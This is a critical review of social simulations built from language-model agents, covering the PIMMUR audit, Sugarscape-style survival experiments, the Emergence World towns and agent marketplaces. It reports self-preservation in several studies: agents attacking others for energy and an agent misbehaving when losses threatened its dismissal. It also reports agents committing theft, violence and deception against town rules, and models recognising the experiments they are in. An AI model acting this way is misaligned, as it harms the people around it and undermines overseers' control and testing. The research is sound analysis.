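Here $p$ is the influence of advertising and $q$ the influence of other adopters. If $p = 0.01$, $q = 0.15$ and a fifth of people have already adopted the product, another 3.2 percent of the population adopts it in the next step, usually a year. To estimate the effect of more advertising, a modeller can raise $p$ and run the model again.

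Now suppose that 100 language-model agents talk to one another and decide for themselves whether to buy the product. A conversation takes minutes, so either one chat has to stand for a year of changing opinions or the simulation has to generate years of chat. Most real conversation is about something else, so the modeller tells the agents to stick to the product. They may still never decide, so the modeller limits the number of turns. The modeller may then want to add a rule, for instance that anyone who has seen six advertisements must buy, but that would make the conversations pointless. The agents also have to stay in character while changing their minds believably over many years. The simulation produces an adoption curve and a vast quantity of dialogue, but it has no $p$ or $q$ to adjust. The agents are more realistic than rule-based ones but still recognisably unhuman, which Zeng and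 colleagues call an "uncanny valley".

This is a serious problem for generative explanation. If language-model agents form segregated neighbourhoods, researchers can tell that something in the model and its prompts was enough to cause this, but not what it was. Zeng and colleagues think such agents are better suited to mock trials, negotiations and classroom role-play, where the wording itself matters.

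They ran no simulation, and their claim that such models lack clear controls is too strong. In *On The Limits of Agency in Agent-based Models*, Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025) simulated 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic, using prompts that included each person's age, sex and income, local case numbers and any stimulus payment. Asking GPT-3.5 about every person would have been far too slow, so they grouped similar people. They asked the model several times whether a member of each group would isolate at home and whether that person would go to work. They then drew each individual's decisions at random, using the proportion of yes answers as the probability. With 100 groups and two decisions, for example, this takes 200 questions per step, each repeated, instead of almost 17 million.

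Their simulation does have adjustable settings, which they fitted to real case and unemployment figures. They report that it performed better than both simple rules and a smaller population of fully individual language-model agents. But the simulated New Yorkers neither talk nor remember conversations. Each decision is made at random, much as in a rule-based version of the Bass model, but with a probability supplied by a language model. The approach seems promising largely because it leaves out most of what made Smallville's agents lifelike.

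### Agents that recognise the experiment

Language models were trained on the social science that researchers use them to test. *The PIMMUR Principles* (September 2026 version) audits 576 simulation studies from 350 papers. PIMMUR stands for six criteria for claims about human society.

| Criterion | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background or character | 85.4% |
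| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to statistics from the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from round to round | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not steer agents towards the result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models cannot tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | The researchers compare the outcome with human data | 36.1% |

These percentages leave out studies that gave too little information to judge. Only 14 studies, or 2.4 percent, met all six criteria, while 91.1 percent clearly failed at least one.

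The auditors tested for awareness by showing six current models each study's instructions and asking what the simulation was about. The models identified it in 65.2 percent of cases. They recognised about 84 percent of strategic games and social dilemmas, but only a quarter of open-ended agent societies, the category most like Smallville. But none of the ten studies in that category met the realism criterion. Sugarscape is famous, and the audit names Masumori and Ikegami's version as one that models could easily recognise.

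The recognition figure may overstate how often models recognised the experiments during the original studies. Many of those studies used older models, which may not have recognised what a 2026 model does, and a model that can name an experiment when asked may not think of it while playing a villager. The auditors argue that the problem grows as models improve, because models from around 2025 recognised only 50.8 percent of cases in their pilot review. But the pilot covered a different and much smaller set of papers, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

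The same six models classified 50.6 percent of prompts as steering agents towards the expected result. The prompts in one study of fake news included an instruction to show confirmation bias. When the auditors deleted that instruction, the share of agents who ended up believing the fake news fell from 56 to 33 percent.

The models objected to 50.6 percent of the prompts on average, but GPT-5.6 objected to 72 percent and Gemini 3.7 to only 27 percent. The auditors also compared the models with human judges on 33 simulations. Agreement was modest, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The models tended to treat an assigned personality as steering, while the human judges did not, so the true figure may be lower than 50.6 percent. It may also be higher, because many studies published only part of their prompts and the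 missing parts may be worse.

### Two experiments run again

The auditors reran five published experiments with their criteria enforced. One tested social balance, Fritz Heider's theory that relationships among three people tend to settle until either all three are friends or two are friends with a shared enemy. A later version also allows three mutual enemies. The original study told each agent who liked whom and asked how it would change its own relationships. In the rerun, the agents had personalities and had to work out the relationships from conversation. Across 640 runs of each version, the share of balanced outcomes fell from 60.7 to 34.4 percent.

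*The PIMMUR Principles* attributes most of this fall to hiding the theory from the models. But the rerun also hid the relationships, so some of the fall may reflect missing information, since an agent that doesn't know two others are enemies has no reason to take sides. The models' written reasoning is better evidence for the paper's explanation. It often cited Heider's theory explicitly in the original version, whereas in the rerun an agent with two friends who were enemies would typically notice the conflict and stay friends with both.

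The other rerun concerned how social networks grow. Newcomers to a network often befriend people who already have many friends, so a few members become far more popular than the rest. In the original study, each new agent saw only the existing members' names and how many friends each had. The models favoured certain names, so the researchers had to shuffle them. In the rerun, each newcomer talked to every existing member and chose friends based on its impressions, without seeing how popular anyone was.

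A few very popular agents emerged anyway. In both versions, the distribution of friendships was compatible with a power law, in which the number of agents with $k$ friends falls roughly as $k^{-\alpha}$. The estimated $\alpha$ was 1.90 for the original and 2.13 for the rerun, a difference well within the margin of error. With only 300 agents per network, this is a fairly weak test. The mechanism must also have changed, since newcomers could no longer see who was popular. Perhaps the friendliest agents made the best impression. The same pattern can have more than one cause, as with segregation on Schelling's checkerboard.

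The five reruns can't show how much of the wider literature would hold up if rerun. The auditors chose only papers that had released complete code, failed at least one of two key criteria and claimed a resemblance to human behaviour. The reruns also used older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.

### Matching the claim to the test

Defenders of the method can reply that human subjects also guess the purpose of experiments. The audit itself cites a 1991 study in which economics students reached the textbook equilibrium more often than others did. Psychologists responded by disguising their experiments, and modellers can do the same. The auditors also suggest using models trained only on old text. Talkie-13B, a model built to have the knowledge of 1930, should have no information about Heider's theory or Sugarscape, though it would presumably also simulate social media users poorly.

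Others would limit what researchers claim. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) recommends the method mainly for finding social patterns and generating hypotheses, partly because language models tend to produce an "average persona" with too little variety in behaviour. Anthis and colleagues recommend similar uses for now, so critics and defenders disagree more about how soon better uses will be possible than about current ones.

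*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes that the strength of a claim should depend on how well the result holds up when the simulation is changed. An exploratory study needs the least testing, a claim about mechanisms needs more, and advice on policy needs the most. Suppose a simulation produces echo chambers, groups of users who hear mainly from people who agree with them. If many agents land in different groups on each run, or if a small change in the program alters how the groups treat one another, the result may still suggest something worth studying in people, but it would be a poor reason to redesign a social network.

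## The view that societies of AI agents are worth studying in themselves

A simulation of language-model agents can be worth studying even if the agents are poor stand-ins for people. Companies have begun to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to negotiate, set prices and buy goods. A simulation of these agents need not resemble a human society, because it runs the same software that acts in the world. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes its experiments, which study the agents' own behaviour, from agent-based modelling, which uses agents to study an economy.

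When AI agents are themselves the subject of study, researchers can test the very model that a company plans to use, whereas nobody could check the rules that the simulated Anasazi households followed. The agreeableness of Smallville's agents made them a doubtful guide to human villages, but it is a useful finding about AI agents, because a shopping agent that never refuses an offer will cost its owner money. To validate the simulation, researchers still have to show that the agents would behave the same way with a real employer's instructions, real tools and real money.

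### Sugarscape with language models

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, took their design directly from Epstein and Axtell. They put agents on a 30 by 30 grid, with energy in place of sugar, and compared eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Agents used 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put and 150 to reproduce, and gained 50 by landing on an energy source. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also send messages, share energy or attack. Their prompt did not include survival as a goal, but they still foraged, and when energy was plentiful they reproduced and shared it.

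The best-known result comes from a harsher test, in which two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. Killing the other agent would let an agent survive at most about 20 more steps. A second version of the test added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt.

| Model | Trials with an attack | With the "game" sentence | Trials with sharing | With the "game" sentence |
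|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |

The other three OpenAI models never attacked either. (In their text, Masumori and Ikegami describe the opposite pattern for Gemini 2.5 Flash, saying it was peaceful only without the extra sentence.) They conclude that training on human writing gives language models something like a survival instinct, and that larger models are more aggressive. The claim about size fits their results poorly, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test.

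The paper does not state the number of trials, but it must be very small, because every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. Claude Sonnet 4 shared energy an average of 0.333 times per trial, with a standard deviation of 0.816, which matches one trial with two shares and five with none. So GPT-4o probably attacked in five out of six trials, and in one out of six with the extra sentence. If that sentence made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8 percent of the time.

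The prompt also told agents they could "attack and kill other agents in your local view to get their energy". Energy was almost the only thing an agent could gain or lose, so a model choosing its next move had little else to pursue. Masumori and Ikegami tried milder wordings, such as "attack" alone, and saw similar behaviour in preliminary runs. The word "kill" alone therefore doesn't explain the behaviour, but a better test would leave out the reward or give the agents an unrelated task.

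Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's restraint in the "game" version suggests that its earlier aggression was genuine. That is possible, since a person who would fight for food in a famine may be generous in a board game. But a model with no drive to survive could produce the same results by continuing a story about starvation in one case and a friendly game in the other. Models may also recognise the set-up, which the PIMMUR audit lists as easy to identify.

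In another experiment, agents were asked to fetch treasure from the far side of a lethal poison zone. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but in only a third of trials with the poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Those three got about 6.7 steps north on average, compared with 14 for most models on the safe route, so the poison probably killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, turning back is weak evidence that an agent put survival above its task, because carrying on would not have completed it.

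All eight models are now out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the two-agent test on 2026 models. Related experiments have had mixed results. In *Survive at All Costs*, a 2026 study of models under threat, an agent managing a company's finances worked properly under normal conditions but misbehaved when further losses would mean its dismissal. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) found less ruthlessness among small open models that had to earn energy by answering exam questions. The prompt made survival the main motivation, but when the researchers also told agents to maximise the group's total energy, they donated energy to restart others that had run out, sometimes shutting themselves down as a result. Agents rarely chose sabotage when the researchers made it available.

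Training can affect how agents behave more than the prompt does. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Sugarscape with 100 agents running on Qwen3-14B, an open model. Half needed mostly sugar and half mostly spice, so they had to trade. Sugarscape's original trading rule guaranteed delivery, but these agents negotiated in words and could keep what they had promised to hand over. The prompt told all of them to put their own interests first. Of their interactions, 21.6 percent ended in a completed trade, and 13 percent of deaths were from old age and the rest from starvation. A second population had the same prompt, but its model had been trained on cooperative reasoning from a different game. There, 91.5 percent of interactions ended in a completed trade, and 85 percent of deaths were from old age.

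In the other game, Hsing and colleagues also found that one trained agent could persuade untrained teammates to cooperate. In the Sugarscape comparison, however, every agent in the second population had been trained.

### Five towns

Emergence AI's *Emergence World* names video games and Smallville as its predecessors, not Sugarscape, though its agents also have to earn energy to stay alive. The company built five towns of ten agents, identical except for the language model, and ran them for 15 days. Each town's rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents had tools for committing some of these offences.

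| Model running the town | Recorded crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within seven days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | Town collapsed after about four days |
| Mixture of models | 352 | Seven agents died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes still rising at the end |

Gemini's and Grok's towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day, but Gemini's had a far higher total because it lasted longer. A low count can also mislead. GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost no crimes, but they died because they failed to do what they needed to survive. This is some evidence against the idea that all language models have a survival instinct, although these agents may just have been bad at the task.

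Emergence AI reports that Claude's agents cast 98 percent of their 332 votes in favour of whatever was proposed, and likens this to rubber-stamping. Fortune (2026) described Claude's town more favourably, as a "largely stable democratic society".

Agents running on Claude did commit crimes in the mixed town. Emergence AI infers that safety depends on the surrounding population as well as on the model, so testing a model among its own copies may not be enough. This seems plausible, but the evidence is thin. The company ran each set-up "several times" and reports figures from one representative run. It says the broad pattern held across runs, but it doesn't give the number of runs or how much the results varied, so readers can't tell how often Claude's agents committed crimes, or whether they were copying their neighbours or defending themselves.

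### Trade, prices and wealth among AI agents

An agent economy is a market or other system of exchange in which AI agents make the offers, purchases and deals. In an early experiment, the AI Economist (2020), Stephan Zheng and others trained simulated workers and a simulated tax-setter by trial and error to look for better tax policies. In the Google DeepMind proposal *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues classify agent economies by whether somebody designed them and by how easily events inside them affect the human economy. They expect that, by default, an unplanned agent economy will emerge that is closely connected to the human one. A crash among agents could then spread to the human economy, much as automated trading is thought to have set off the sudden market collapse of 2010.

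Most experiments on agent economies resemble Sugarscape but do not draw on it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) does not cite Epstein and Axtell, and Struski and colleagues based their design on auctions that the economist Vernon Smith ran with human traders. Like Sugarscape's simulations of trade, these experiments examine who gains from exchange, whether prices settle and who ends up rich.

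In Magentic Marketplace, Microsoft's simulated market, agents for up to 100 customers deal with agents for 300 businesses. An order that meets all of a customer's requirements is worth twice its average price, and any other order is worth nothing. If a meal usually costs $10, a customer who pays $8 for it gains $12 if the order meets every requirement, but loses $8 if the restaurant lacks the requested parking. The best models came close to the largest possible total gain when the program gave them the three best matches.

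The agents did worse when they chose from more search results. Going from 3 results to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Every model also favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60 to 100 percent of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. These figures come from five runs with models that are now old.

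In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real possessions for 69 employees, each with $100 to spend, and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of three additional runs, held only for comparison, the company gave each person either its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, or the weaker Haiku 4.5. Across all four runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was only $12. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and those who lost out didn't notice their disadvantage. The quality of the model helped decide who prospered, as vision and metabolism do in Sugarscape.

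Struski and colleagues tested whether prices settle. They gave 11 buyers and 11 sellers private price limits, chosen so that supply would equal demand at $2.00 with six trades. All the agents could see every offer, unlike Sugarscape's traders, who deal only with neighbours. The table shows results from the fifth and final round, averaged over ten runs for each model, beside Smith's result with human traders.

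| Traders | Trades | Average price | Spread around $2.00 | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |

The smallest model did best. GPT-5.4's agents often improved their offers by only one cent at a time and left profitable trades undone, even though everyone could see all the offers. That visibility might have helped Sugarscape's traders. Sugarscape's prices fail to settle for other reasons, since its rule makes neighbours trade whenever both would gain.

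Prices also depend on how a company sets up its agents. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated two sellers of the same product, with all customers going to the cheaper one. In theory, the sellers should undercut each other until their prices are close to cost. Agents that saw both sellers' past prices and set a new price every period kept prices high, but agents that worked from summaries, and only occasionally chose the probabilities of charging different prices, moved their prices towards cost when they faced each other. *Agent Bazaar*, a 2026 study of simulated marketplaces, found the opposite failure, in which sellers undercut one another until their prices fell below cost.

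Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) provide the fullest evidence on wealth in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* They modelled a district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 agents and 762 businesses, and tracked every rupee. Businesses earned 4.6 times as much with many tourists as with few, but wages barely differed and owners changed only 0.3 percent of menu prices. Twenty agents who each received a grant of 5,000 rupees still held almost 97 percent of the money about two weeks later.

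Agents' wealth rankings also seemed fixed after two weeks, with a correlation of 0.964 between starting and final ranks. The correlation fell to 0.832 after 12 weeks and to 0.752 in the one run that lasted 26 weeks. Sugarscape's wealth distribution also takes time to settle, but running the model for longer takes very little extra computing.

### How deployed agents differ from Sugarscape's inhabitants

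Sugarscape draws each agent's vision and metabolism separately. Many deployed AI agents are copies of a few models, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of $n$ agents misjudges a product's value by a random error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two agents' errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If 100 agents make independent errors, their average is typically off by a tenth of $\sigma$. If the correlation between their errors is, say, 0.5, the average is off by about $0.71\sigma$, no better than the average of two independent agents. All the models Microsoft tested preferred first offers, which suggests that even rival companies' models have errors in common. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, a 2026 study using GPT-5.1, single sellers attracted the vast majority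 of customers. A Sugarscape result that depends on differences between agents balancing out therefore may not carry over to AI agents. Sugarscape's inequality result is safer, since Stevenson's identical agents became unequal too.

Deployed agents act for owners, unlike Sugarscape's agents, which keep what they gather. If ten agents hold $10 each, the Gini coefficient among them is 0. But if one person owns nine of them and another owns the tenth, the Gini coefficient between the two owners is 0.4. Researchers can therefore infer little about inequality among people from inequality among agents unless they know who owns what. An agent can also serve its owner badly, which cannot happen in Sugarscape. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on the prices it got, once Anthropic allowed for sellers' higher asking prices.

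Hunger limits Sugarscape's population and removes poor foragers, but a deployed agent need not starve. Its operator can pause it, restart it or run a thousand copies, as long as somebody pays for the computing. Owners can still select among agents, perhaps keeping the cheapest or most profitable. In Hansen and colleagues' simulation, the smallest models used 30 units of energy to generate 1,000 tokens (fragments of text), and the largest used 45. The larger models used more energy than they earned, even when the researchers set the same rate for every model. Sugarscape's population crashes are a useful guide only if agents face a similarly hard limit on resources. Copying also makes it unsafe to assume that each trader is a separate agent, since *Agent Bazaar* includes a single agent posing as many sellers.

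Sugarscape agents cannot break the trading rule because it is part of the program that moves them, but deployed markets need people to design and enforce rules. Tomašev and colleagues propose automated overseers that flag suspicious activity, a second automated layer that can freeze accounts or transactions, and human experts for the hardest cases. They also suggest giving every user's agent an equal budget to bid for shared resources, though a more capable agent might still bid better. Sugarscape starts its agents with unequal, random endowments and has no authority that can redistribute them. Because its inequality is a warning about one set of rules, it is a poor forecast for a market with different ones.

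Finally, anyone can run Sugarscape hundreds of times, but simulations with language models are expensive. Regmi and colleagues planned 30 runs for each main condition and managed nine. Their 91 usable runs consumed 21.5 billion tokens. When Kremer-Herman and Gupta repeated Sugarscape's disease experiment 20 times, everyone died in two of the runs. An outcome that common has a 39 percent chance of never appearing in nine runs. With so few runs, researchers also cannot change one setting after another to find what causes a pattern, as they can with Sugarscape. The results may not last either, because replacing the language model in Regmi and colleagues' town changed every outcome they measured.
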